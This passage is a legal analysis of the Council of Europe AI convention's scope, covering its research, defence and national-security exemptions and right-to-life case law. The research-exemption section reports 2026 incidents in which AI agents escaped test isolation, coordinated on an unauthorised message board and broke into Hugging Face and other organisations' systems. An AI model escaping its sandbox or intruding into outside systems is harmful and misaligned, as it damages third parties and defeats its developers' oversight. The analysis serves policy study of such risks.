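Someone harmed by a model also couldn't easily use the convention against its developer in an EU court. The EU's Court of Justice lets people rely directly on a provision of an international agreement only if it is clear, precise and needs no further measure to give it effect, and most of the convention's duties require parties to adopt measures. However, judges try to interpret EU law consistently with treaties the EU has joined, so the convention could influence how they read an unclear part of the Act.

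### The United States and the White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are based in the United States. Google DeepMind, which does much of Google's frontier research, is based in London, and Mistral, the best-known European developer, is in Paris. Developers in China are entirely outside the convention because China has not signed it.

The United States and the United Kingdom both signed the convention on the first day, but neither has ratified it. As of 9 November 2026, the Council of Europe had recorded no ratifications after Bosnia and Herzegovina's. The convention therefore does not require the United States to regulate its leading AI developers, and it would not do so even if it entered into force without US ratification. A US president ordinarily needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, although presidents have joined many international agreements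 without that vote.

If the United States ratified the convention, its government might present the White House Accord on Super Intelligence as one of its "other appropriate measures". President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord on 29 September 2026. It is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes its wording at length.

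Under the accord, each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and to ensure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check these controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator will assess them independently. A board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. However, the accord sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The signers accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law as the technology develops.

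The accord is more specific than the convention about frontier risks. It names biological and chemical threats and covers training as well as deployment. Paragraph 29 allows voluntary measures, so a government could reasonably cite the accord as part of its response to those risks.

The accord would not be enough to satisfy all of Article 3(1)(b), though, so the United States would need to point to other laws as well. A Party must address risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law from private AI activity in general, but the accord covers only six companies, and the threats it names do not include discrimination or surveillance. Each Party must also have an independent oversight body, and auditors who work with the companies would not obviously qualify. It would be hard to settle whether the accord was adequate for frontier models in particular, because the convention has no standard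 for judging that.

### One developer under three governments

Suppose a company has trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and found in testing that it can break into poorly defended corporate networks with little human direction. The company wants to release the model next month. Assume that the convention is in force, no exemption applies, and the company sells only in its home market. The third government in the comparison is a hypothetical Party that relies on an accord like the American one and has no other relevant law.

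| | EU | Party that chose Norway's option | Party relying on a voluntary accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the company's duties come from | The AI Act | Whatever national measures the Party uses to carry out Chapters II to VI | The company's own promise |
| Testing | The Act requires it to evaluate the model | The Party must have measures that require testing "where appropriate" | It has promised to monitor capabilities and work with an outside evaluator |
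| Reducing the cyber risk | The Act requires it to assess and mitigate the risk | The Party must have measures to prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | It has promised to fix the problems that its controls reveal |
| Who can stop the release | The Commission can restrict or withdraw the model | A national authority, if the Party has given it that power | The company's board |

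In the EU, the company would owe these duties even if the EU had never joined the convention, because the Act came first. Under the voluntary accord, ratification would not have to change anything for the company, since the government can keep its existing arrangement. The convention could make the most difference to a Party that chose Norway's option and had no law on frontier models. Its government would have to explain how existing measures met Article 16 for this model, and might pass a law to fill the gap. Norway may end up with rules close to the EU's, because as a member of the European Economic Area it adopts much of the EU's market law.

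Realistically, the company would also sell abroad, which makes the EU's rules more important. The AI Act applies to any developer that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is established. The EU's declaration also covers what companies do "in the European Union", whatever their nationality. An American developer that sells a frontier model in the EU must therefore meet the Act's requirements, even though its own government is not a Party. It could avoid those requirements by keeping the model off the EU market, as it might with a model meant only for internal use.

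## What does the research exemption leave out?

The convention may not cover a developer that keeps a model inside the company, even in a country that has ratified it and applies it in full to private companies. Article 3(3) excludes research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless someone tests them in a way that could interfere with people's rights. This leaves out little for most products, because a recruitment program, for example, harms nobody until an employer runs it on applicants, but a frontier model can do damage before it is made available. In July 2026, a model that OpenAI never intended to release broke into another company's servers while OpenAI was testing it.

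### A test in three steps

The treaty text sets out the exemption in one sentence, which a lawyer could turn into three questions:

1. Is the activity research and development?
2. Is the system "not yet made available for use"?
3. Does anyone carry out testing "or similar activities" in a way that has the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy and the rule of law?

The exemption applies if the answers are yes, yes and no. The convention defines none of these terms.

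It is usually easy to decide whether an activity is research. Training a model is research and development in any ordinary sense, while using a finished model to answer customers' emails is not. It is harder to decide whether a model has been made available, and most of the uncertainty about frontier models comes from that question.

The exception for testing has a low threshold, since it requires only a "potential" to interfere, not actual harm or intent. Read literally, "and" would mean that a test had to threaten human rights, democracy and the rule of law all at once. The drafters probably did not mean this, because paragraph 25 of the Council of Europe's explanatory report describes the same threshold with "or". However, the exception depends on how people test a model, so the model's abilities alone do not trigger it. A model that can help design a pathogen stays exempt if the company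 tests it on an isolated machine, while a much weaker model loses the exemption if a hospital tries it out on real patients.

It is also unclear how much of a research project the convention covers when a test is risky. A government might accept that it covers only the test. But the exemption applies to "research and development activities" unless such testing takes place, so the whole project arguably loses its exemption. Paragraph 33 of the explanatory report slightly favours this second reading, because it treats the absence of risky testing as a condition for exempting the research.

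### Available to whom?

Article 3(3) does not specify who must be able to use a system before it counts as available. The French version, "rendus disponibles à l'utilisation", is no more specific. On a narrow reading, which gives developers the larger exemption, a developer makes a system available only by supplying it to someone outside the company, such as a customer. On a wide reading, a system is available once anyone, including the developer's own staff, can use it for real work.

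The best evidence for the narrow reading is the drafters' list of lifecycle activities in paragraph 15. It separates "supply/making the systems available for use" from "deployment", which suggests that making a system available means handing it over to others. The objection that a system in deployment must have become available earlier is not decisive, because the drafters noted that these activities do not always happen in sequence.

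The wide reading fits the treaty's words and purpose better. The drafters took the EU AI Act into account, but where the Act's equivalent terms refer to the market, they wrote "for use" and mentioned neither the market nor the public. The narrow reading is also hard to reconcile with Article 3(1)(a), which applies the convention in full to public authorities. Under that reading, if a police force built its own face-recognition program and never shared it, the program would never become available, and the convention might never apply to its design.

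A Party that preferred the narrow reading would still have a respectable argument, though the Conference of the Parties could recommend the wide one.

### Earlier drafts and the AI Act

The research exemption changed considerably during the negotiations. On 7 July, the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) exempted research whether or not the system was available. The committee's chair had proposed this, and the negotiators had not yet discussed it. By 18 December, the Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights* (2023) listed several competing versions. The table compares them with the final text and Article 2(8) of the AI Act.

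| Text | Research it exempts | What ends the exemption |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 draft | All research and development on AI systems | Testing or other use that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |
| December 2023, Option A | The same | The same |
| December 2023, Option B | Research, with "and development" in brackets | Testing or other use as above or, in a rival wording, risky design and development too |
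| December 2023, alternative under Option B | None | Not applicable |
| December 2023, Option C | None, but the convention would not prevent research that meets national law | Not applicable |
| Final text | Research and development on systems not yet made available for use | Testing or similar activities that could interfere |
| AI Act, Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service | Testing in real-world conditions |

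The final text exempts less research than the July draft, because the convention now covers research on systems that are already available. But the negotiators also dropped the words "or otherwise used". Under the July wording, a company that used an unreleased model for its own work in a way that threatened people's rights would have lost the exemption. Under the final wording, someone would also have to show that this use was similar to testing. The explanatory report gives no reason for the change.

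Babická and Giacomin contrast the final exemption with an original version that expressly covered the design and development of AI systems. The July draft covered both but also exempted research, so the contrast is less sharp than they suggest. Their stronger objections are that the exemption prevents an early check on whether a technology respects human rights, and that the convention does not explain how to identify potentially harmful research.

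The AI Act is clearer about a company's own use. It treats an AI system as put into service when a company first supplies it to a user in the EU, or starts using it there itself, for its intended purpose, so internal use can end the exemption for a system. But the Act's duties on general-purpose models begin when a model goes on the market. Under recital 97, they do not apply to a model that its developer uses only for internal processes, if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Some internal deployment therefore falls outside the law through which the EU carries out the convention.

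The convention may cover more than the Act in two respects. First, the Act separately exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and the convention has no such rule. A research model that a company shares with universities would be available for use on either reading of Article 3(3). Second, the Act's rule on real-world testing seems to concern planned tests outside the laboratory. A laboratory test that reaches outside systems by accident fits the convention's exception more easily, because that exception depends on what the testing could do.

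### What still applies to exempt research

Article 3(3) operates "without prejudice" to two other provisions, so they still apply to exempt research. One is Article 13, on controlled environments for building and testing AI under official supervision. The drafters' main example is a regulatory sandbox, in which a company tries out a product while a regulator watches and advises. They thought such arrangements could reveal problems before widespread deployment, and they expressly included training among the activities a regulator might supervise.

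Under the July 2023 draft, each Party "shall provide" a controlled environment for testing AI in research. In the December draft, the negotiators put weaker alternatives in brackets, such as "is encouraged" and "enable, as appropriate". The final text only calls on Parties to enable these environments "as appropriate", so it would be hard to fault a Party that sets up none. Parties also don't have to make frontier developers use the environments they set up.

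The other provision is Article 25(2), under which Parties "shall, as appropriate" tell one another about significant effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, including risks that have arisen in research. The July draft already mentioned research, and the final text adds risks relating to the private sector. Article 25(2) is the convention's most useful provision for unreleased frontier models. If a government learned that a model in training had deceived its testers, it would have a treaty-based reason to warn other Parties.

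The government would first have to find out, though. Article 25(2) does not require a company to report anything to its government, and Article 16's monitoring and documentation duties do not apply to exempt research. Employees might speak up, but the convention gives them no specific protection. The December draft had a bracketed article on whistleblowers, but the final text has none.

The drafters added in paragraph 33 that exempt research should still comply with human-rights law, national law and recognised standards of scientific ethics. These obligations exist independently of the convention.

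### Training, internal deployment and closed tests

Assume that the convention is in force, that a developer's home state is a Party that applies Chapters II to VI to companies, and that no other exemption applies.

Suppose first that the developer is training a new frontier model. This is research, and nobody can use the model yet. In early training, the model learns to predict text and takes no action in the world, so the exemption very probably applies. Later, developers often use reinforcement learning, which looks much more like testing because the model attempts tasks on a computer and receives a score. If the model can reach outside systems during this training, a regulator could reasonably call it a "similar activity" and bring it back into the treaty's scope.

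Internal deployment is the hardest case. Suppose the company's engineers now use the unreleased model every day to write software and manage the company's computers. The government could argue that this is ordinary business, so the exemption never applied. The company might answer that the work is research because much of the software is for training the next model. If so, whether the convention applies depends on the meaning of "made available". Under the wide reading, the staff's access is enough for the convention to apply, but under the narrow one the company has supplied the model to nobody and remains exempt, perhaps for years. The exception for risky testing might not bring this use under the convention, because the engineers are not testing anything.

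The clearest case for exemption is a closed safety evaluation, such as one in which a company asks its model about pathogens on isolated computers and lets only a few cleared experts read the answers. The test concerns a catastrophic risk but has little potential to interfere with anyone's rights. Governments also presumably want companies to run such tests, and heavy paperwork could discourage them.

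Under Article 16, Parties must require testing, where appropriate, before a system becomes available for first use. Companies would do that testing at the stage that Article 3(3) exempts, so the two provisions seem to conflict. They are compatible if the testing duty is a condition of release, because a Party can forbid a company to supply an untested model without regulating how the company does its research. On the wide reading of availability, the company would have to finish the tests before its own engineers started using the model.

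### An evaluation that reached outside systems

An evaluation can start as a closed test and stop being one without the company noticing. This happened in 2026 while OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. It had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in public products. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own, got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

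| Date in 2026 | Event, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a message for other agents on an internal service |
| 26 May | An agent gains unintended access to the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, and later resumes its cyber evaluations |
| 10–13 July | Agents find login details for Hugging Face accounts and break into the company's systems |
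| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity and to the link with Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its involvement |

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. Some agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI's earlier report (2026). Between 13 and 19 July, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. It locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its most advanced training runs.

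Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used an unauthorised message board (Greenblatt, 2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's account of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked the investigators to examine only those seven days. The account of May and June therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's own investigation.

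The convention was not yet in force, but if it had applied to OpenAI, the exception for risky testing would almost certainly have brought the evaluation back into scope. Agents that can enter servers and take private data have the potential to interfere with the right to privacy, whether or not they harm anyone. OpenAI did not intend the attack, but intent is irrelevant under Article 3(3).

The exemption may not have covered all the models. OpenAI said the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the market. Research on an available system is not exempt. But OpenAI could argue that the version with reduced safeguards was a different system, which it had not made available outside the company.

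The date when the exception would have begun to apply is harder to determine. It applied by 10 July at the latest, when the agents turned to Hugging Face's accounts. One can argue for an earlier date, because a test has the potential to interfere with people's rights as soon as its isolation is unreliable. An internal team at OpenAI had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several such signs. If a risky test ends the exemption for the whole project, the treaty would also cover the May training run.

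OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own tests. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet from a test environment, or while interacting with one, and entered an outside organisation's real systems. An outside partner had supplied the environments. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incident happened in April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*.

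Mexico Business News reported in *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* that Anthropic began its review on 23 July, suspended all its cyber evaluations the same day and informed the organisations on 27 July. The models had wrongly continued to treat their environment as a simulation. Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. The exception would probably have applied here too, but nobody would have known it for about three months.

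These cases show that Article 3(3) is circular. Whether an evaluation is exempt depends on whether its isolation works. A regulator would normally check the isolation under the risk-management duties, but those duties do not apply to an exempt evaluation. A Party could avoid this problem by presuming that any test of a model's hacking ability has the potential to interfere with rights, unless the company shows that its isolation is sound. The convention does not require this presumption, but the word "potential" allows it, and failures at two leading developers within a few months make it reasonable.

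### Why coverage after release comes too late

In paragraph 34, the Council of Europe addresses the worry that research would escape scrutiny. It explains that a system made available for use as a result of research must "in principle" comply with the convention, "including in regard to their design and development". After a release, a regulator could therefore ask how the company trained and tested its model. A company that expects to release a model would have a reason to keep good records and avoid practices it could not later defend.

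This works reasonably well for a biased recruitment program, because the bias does its damage after release and the developer can still correct it, but it works badly for harm that happens during research. Hugging Face had lost control of its server before any regulator could have reviewed the model under paragraph 34. A review would also come too late to prevent the damage if criminals stole a model during training, or if a model in internal deployment copied itself to computers outside the company. A later review might still help to establish responsibility.

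Some models would never undergo the review. OpenAI described the model mainly responsible for the July attack as an internal research prototype that was "never intended for public release". On the narrow reading of availability, paragraph 34 would never apply to it, however capable it was. A developer might also keep its most dangerous models in-house because they are too dangerous to sell, so the models that most needed supervision could stay exempt longest.

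Article 22 allows a Party to close this gap in its own law. The Party could require developers to report any test that reaches outside systems, or to have an independent reviewer check the isolation before the test begins. If such a reporting rule had applied to OpenAI, a regulator might have learned of the late-May internet access about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

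## What do the defence and national-security exemptions leave out?

The research exemption covers only systems that are not yet available for use. The exemptions for national defence and national security do not end at that point, so they can cover a system from design to retirement. Frontier models are likely to raise questions under both, because armed forces buy the same models as everyone else and governments often treat risks such as help with building weapons as security problems.

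### Defence is outside, security is optional

Article 3(4) reads in full, "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took this wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, the 1949 treaty that founded the organisation, where it limits what the Council itself may deal with. According to Babická and Giacomin, the Statute keeps the Council out of matters such as military spending, weaponry, alliances and the conduct of operations.

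That history supports a narrow reading of Article 3(4), but the wide reading is probably right. The Statute has not stopped the European Court of Human Rights from judging what soldiers do to people. If the words mean the same in both treaties, Article 3(4) excludes military policy but not the effects of military AI on people's rights. However, the convention deals only with effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so on this reading Article 3(4) would exclude almost nothing. The explanatory report also calls the clause an exemption in paragraph 36 and adds that international law still covers AI activities relating to defence. The drafters would hardly have needed to add this if the convention covered those activities.

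Under Article 3(2), a Party "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to activities related to protecting its national-security interests, but it may choose to apply the convention to its intelligence services. The clause includes an "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the Party's democratic institutions. Article 3(4) has no equivalent wording.

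Unlike the research exemption, the defence and national-security exemptions do not preserve the duty to share information under Article 25(2). If a government learned from a defence project that a model was deceiving its testers, the convention would not require it to warn anyone.

### What paragraph 32 keeps in scope

The security exemption applies "regardless of the type of entities" doing the work (explanatory report, paragraph 32), so it can cover a company or a university as well as a spy agency. The convention normally covers government contractors' work in full, but if a company runs a chatbot for an intelligence service, the Party may exempt that work.

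The exemption applies only "if and insofar" as an activity relates to protecting national security. Dual-use systems, which have both security and other uses, therefore stay in scope for their other uses. Most frontier models are dual-use. Their uses are fairly easy to separate, since an intelligence analyst's work and a student's request for essay help are different activities. Training is harder to separate, because one training run produces the model that both of them use. A Party cannot sensibly assess half a training run, so the better view is that the whole run stays in scope if the developer also intends the model for civilian customers.

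This passage concerns national security, and the drafters wrote nothing similar about defence, so a government might argue that it doesn't apply to the defence exemption. But it would be strange if a model sold to millions of people fell outside the convention because an army also used it.

Ordinary law enforcement, including work against threats to public security, also stays in scope as long as national security is not at stake. A police force that uses AI to investigate burglaries must follow the convention's rules. If it searches chatbot records for someone trying to make a nerve agent, the government could call the search crime prevention, national security or both. The more serious the threat, the more easily the state can move its response outside the convention, although Article 1 calls for stronger measures as severity rises.

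### A military contract, a state laboratory and a government test

In 2026 OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused contract terms that it thought violated its principles, and the US government had responded by designating it a national-security risk. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company's agreement would include "red lines" against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but did not expect to need to.

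The United States has not ratified the convention. If it had, military use of OpenAI's models would fall under Article 3(4), and intelligence work could fall under Article 3(2). The risk-management duties in Article 16 would not apply to the military use, and the government could decline to apply them to the intelligence work. People affected by either would have to rely on other law, or on OpenAI's willingness to give up a customer. The convention would still cover the products OpenAI sells to the public and, subject to the research exemption, their training, but not a version trained only for classified military work. It is less clear whether it would cover the Pentagon's use of a model to screen applicants for civilian office jobs. Such screening is not defence policy in any ordinary sense, but Article 3(4) excludes matters "relating to" national defence, and that phrase is loose enough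 for a government to try arguing that the exemption applies.

Suppose a Party trains its own frontier model in a national laboratory. If the model is for science and public services, the government must apply the convention in full because a public authority is doing the work, although the research exemption may delay this. If the defence ministry runs the project for purely military purposes, the convention never applies, even after deployment. The exemption depends on what the government wants the model for, but losing control of the model during training could be equally dangerous in either case.

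The ministry might later release a civilian version. Babická and Giacomin point out that technologies often begin in military settings and are later put to civilian use, sometimes unexpectedly. The civilian version would need measures under Article 16, including testing before first use where appropriate. But paragraph 34, which allows review of a released system's earlier development, concerns only the research exemption. A regulator might therefore have to assess the model without any right under the convention to see how the ministry had trained it.

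The third case is a government institute that tests a company's unreleased model for its ability to help make chemical weapons. The institute is a public authority, but the government could reasonably say that the test protects national security. Exempting the test does little direct harm. It is meant to reduce a danger, and its detailed results could help an attacker, so there is good reason to keep them secret. The main drawback is that the government would have no duty under Article 25(2) to share what it learned, and would not have to let its independent oversight body check the work.

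The institute's involvement would not exempt the company. Article 3(2) gives the Party a choice, so a developer cannot invoke it against its own government. The Party would still have to address the risks of the company's release, even if the official test were secret.

### Who decides what counts as national security?

The convention does not define national security or specify who decides what the term covers. The negotiators considered stricter wording, and in December 2023 the Council of Europe (2023) published several competing versions of the clause. The table compares them with the final text and with a proposal in *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), an opinion adopted by the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, whose members are national parliamentarians.

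| Text | What a Party may exempt | Compliance with international law |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023, Options A and A2 | AI activities to protect "essential" security interests | A condition, introduced by "if" |
| December 2023, Option B | Measures that the Party itself "determines are necessary" for its security | Measures must be consistent with the Party's obligations |
| December 2023, Option C | Activities "necessary" to protect essential security interests | A condition |
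| Parliamentary Assembly, April 2024 | Activities "necessary" to protect security or defence interests | A condition |
| Final text | Activities "related to" protecting security interests | An "understanding" |

Under the final text, an activity only has to relate to protecting national security to fall under the exemption. The negotiators left out the words "essential" and "necessary", which would have forced a government to show that it needed the exemption. But they also did not adopt Option B, which would have made each Party the judge of its own needs. A Party therefore cannot claim that its own view is final, and it must apply the clause in good faith, like any treaty obligation.

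The change from "if" to "with the understanding that" may matter too. Under the earlier wording, a government whose security work violated human rights would have lost the exemption for that work. Now it could argue that the work is still exempt from this treaty, even if it breaches another. Ævarsdóttir (2024), the Icelandic parliamentarian who prepared the Assembly's opinion, concluded in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the reference to human-rights law does not change the nature of the exemption.

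In practice, each Party will decide for itself when the security exemption applies, and other Parties may not find out. A government need not file a declaration to use the exemption, and Ævarsdóttir noted that the reporting duty in Article 24 does not cover it. The Conference of the Parties could recommend a narrower interpretation, and a national court might review a particular decision if national law allowed it.

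### Could a Party exempt all frontier development?

Suppose a Party announced that training any model with more than 10²⁶ operations was a matter of national security. It could argue that such models have obvious military value, that foreign spies want to steal them, and that the exemption covers private companies.

The argument fails mainly because Article 3(2) concerns the *protection* of national security. That includes guarding a model against foreign spies but not training a consumer chatbot, however great a danger the chatbot could pose to national security. The announcement would also conflict with the drafters' rule on dual-use systems and exclude the most powerful companies from the Party's duty under Article 3(1)(b).

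The European Commission reads the exemptions more narrowly still. Its case for ratification, published by EU Monitor, described them as covering activities "exclusively" related to national security, military purposes and research. The convention does not contain the word "exclusively". The Commission was matching the treaty with the AI Act, which exempts systems used exclusively for such purposes. The EU is likely to apply the convention this way, but the Commission's reading does not bind other Parties.

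A government is more likely to exempt frontier development piece by piece. It could fund part of a training run for its intelligence services, classify the safety tests, and place a few of the developer's staff under official secrecy. It could defend each step as related to national security. Another Party would have trouble objecting because it would probably not know about any of these steps.

### Did the treaty need these exemptions?

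Civil-society groups opposed the exemptions throughout the negotiations. The *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024), published by ECNL, a European non-profit law organisation, called on governments to "unequivocally reject blanket exemptions" for national security and defence. More than 90 organisations signed it, according to AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group. AlgorithmWatch warned that governments could use the exemptions for face recognition in public places, AI at borders and the scanning of social-media profiles. These are all forms of surveillance, but the exemptions are vague enough that they could also cover a frontier AI project.

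The critics' proposals still allowed governments to protect national security. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), from the Council of Europe's conference of international non-governmental organisations, offered two alternatives. The treaty could leave national security out and let courts weigh it under existing law, or it could allow restrictions that were set out in law, necessary and proportionate. The Parliamentary Assembly asked for a necessity test and the deletion of Article 3(4). Ævarsdóttir cited a precedent in Convention 108+, the Council's updated data-protection treaty, which covers data processing for national security but permits exceptions.

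A necessity test would have improved the convention's treatment of frontier AI. A military laboratory would have been in scope by default, and its government would have needed a reason for each restriction, though there would still have been no international court to judge those reasons. Governments did not adopt the proposal. The final clauses are almost identical to those in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly had received for comment.

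The usual argument for the exemptions is that governments would not have signed the treaty without them. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*, notes that stricter human-rights treaties often attract fewer ratifications. But Hoxtell, who interviewed people familiar with the negotiations, found that the United States wanted the treaty to cover national security because American officials thought this would make it harder for governments with poor human-rights records to join. The European Commission had no mandate from EU member states to accept this, and the Americans gave way. The argument is therefore plausible for EU governments but not, on this evidence, for the United States. Nobody can test it properly, because no stricter version was opened for signature.

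Governments can also reply that other law applies. In paragraph 32, the drafters wrote that security activities that interfere with human rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of those rights and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. Babická and Giacomin add that the European Convention on Human Rights applies in wartime, since it lets states suspend some obligations then. CINGO objected that the European Convention does not bind the AI treaty's Parties outside Europe. Those Parties may have similar duties under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which all five non-European signatories have joined, but no court issues binding judgments under it.

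The laws of war cover a different part of the problem. A UN expert group is negotiating a text on autonomous weapons, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that the text went through several readings in 2025. States concentrated on how to characterise these weapons and on the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Such rules could limit how an army uses AI to select and attack targets, but they would not obviously apply if a defence ministry lost control of a model during training or an intelligence service's model escaped onto the internet. For those dangers, the most relevant international obligation is probably the state's existing duty to protect life.

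## Do human rights oblige states to prevent an AI catastrophe?

Article 4 requires each Party to keep AI activities consistent with its obligations to protect human rights. Because the convention creates no new rights, Article 4 requires action on frontier models only if those existing obligations already do. The most relevant obligation is the duty to protect life, which judges have developed in cases about a murder, an explosion, a mudslide and decades of toxic waste. None of those cases concerned AI, so any conclusion about frontier models rests on analogy.

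### What Article 4 carries over

Under human-rights law, a state must not kill people unlawfully. It also has a positive obligation to protect them from natural hazards and from dangers that other people create. This positive obligation matters most for frontier models, because private companies build most of them and have no duties under international human-rights law.

In paragraph 41 of the explanatory report, the Council of Europe asks Parties to take stock of their human-rights obligations and institutions. They must ensure that their existing rules are "sufficient and effective to respond to the evolving artificial intelligence landscape", so a Party that relies on its old laws should first check that they still work. Under paragraph 38, Parties may choose their own methods as long as their law meets their obligations. These obligations do not make a Party responsible for every death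 that an AI system causes, because the right to life generally requires states to make reasonable efforts, not to succeed every time.

Human-rights obligations vary between Parties to the AI convention. Bosnia and Herzegovina has joined the European Convention on Human Rights. The EU has not, but its own Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the right to life and gives it the same meaning as the European Convention does. If Canada or Japan ratified the AI convention, their obligations would come mainly from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

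### Immediate threats and dangerous activities

The European Court of Human Rights has the most detailed case law. According to its *Guide on Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which the Court's staff prepared and which does not bind its judges, a state must have rules that protect life and must sometimes also take practical steps to protect people in danger.

*Osman v. the United Kingdom* (1998) set the test for those practical steps. A teacher became fixated on a pupil, wounded him and shot his father dead. The family blamed the police for ignoring warning signs. The Court asked whether the police knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person and failed to take reasonable measures against it. The family could not show this, so the Court found no breach of the right to life. It also held that the duty must not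 place an impossible or disproportionate burden on the authorities.

The duty in *Osman* alone would require little of states on frontier models, because nobody can name the people who would die if a criminal used a model to start an epidemic, or show that it will happen soon. But the Court has also recognised a duty to protect society in general. *Kotilainen and Others v. Finland* (2020) concerned a student who killed people at his school. The police had not taken away his gun, although his internet posts cast doubt on his fitness to own one. The posts contained no specific threats, and nobody could have identified the victims beforehand. The Court still found a violation, because guns are so dangerous that a state must rigorously apply safeguards against their misuse.

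This is a closer match for weapons uplift, since the danger comes from a tool in private hands. The main difference is that people disagree about what an AI model can do, but not about what a gun can do.

Two other judgments deal with hazards that threaten whole communities. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), methane exploded at a rubbish tip and killed people who lived beside it. Experts had warned the authorities nearly two years earlier. In *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008), the authorities had failed to carry out land-planning and emergency-relief policies before a deadly mudslide. The Court found violations of the right to life in both cases.

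The European Court of Human Rights expects states to regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous industrial activities. The rules must require everyone involved to take practical safety measures, and the public must be able to learn about the danger. When a state authorises a dangerous activity, it must reduce the risk to a "reasonable minimum". A state with adequate rules and controls does not breach the right to life merely because one person's negligence causes an accident.

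Many of the measures proposed for frontier models, such as licensing, security and outside supervision, are on that list. A lawyer would still have to persuade the Court that developing or releasing a frontier model is a dangerous activity in this sense. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 helps the argument somewhat, because it showed that a test can harm outsiders, but it exposed data and did not endanger anyone's life. Moreover, the warning in *Öneryıldız* concerned a known gas at a known site, while people who warn about frontier models describe several possible routes to disaster and disagree about most of them.

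However, governments could not easily claim that they were unaware of the risk. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), a domestic-violence case, the Court treated assessing a risk as part of the duty to prevent it, and judged the authorities by what they knew at the time. Governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 have stated on record that they know about the risks of frontier AI.

### Climate change and toxic waste

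*Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) looks like the best precedent for a slow, global danger with many causes. A Swiss association of older women and four individuals complained that their government was doing too little about climate change. The European Court of Human Rights found by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life, according to its *Violations of the European Convention for failing to implement sufficient measures* (2024). It also found unanimously that Switzerland had denied access to a court.

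In *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court of Human Rights did not rule on whether Switzerland had violated the right to life. *Vindicating the ECtHR's Role in Environmental Matters* (Heri, 2025) explains that the Court considered this unnecessary because it had already found another violation. Citing the case as a right-to-life ruling therefore overstates it. The Court did explain, though, that a "real and imminent" risk from climate change means a serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable threat to a particular person's life. The threat must also be reasonably close in time and substance to the harm.

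The Court applied that definition on 30 January 2025 in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy*. For decades, criminal groups and others had dumped, buried and burned waste across 90 municipalities near Naples and Caserta, where 2.9 million people live. A parliamentary commission had noted rising cancer rates there by 1996, but the government passed no laws on the problem until 2013.

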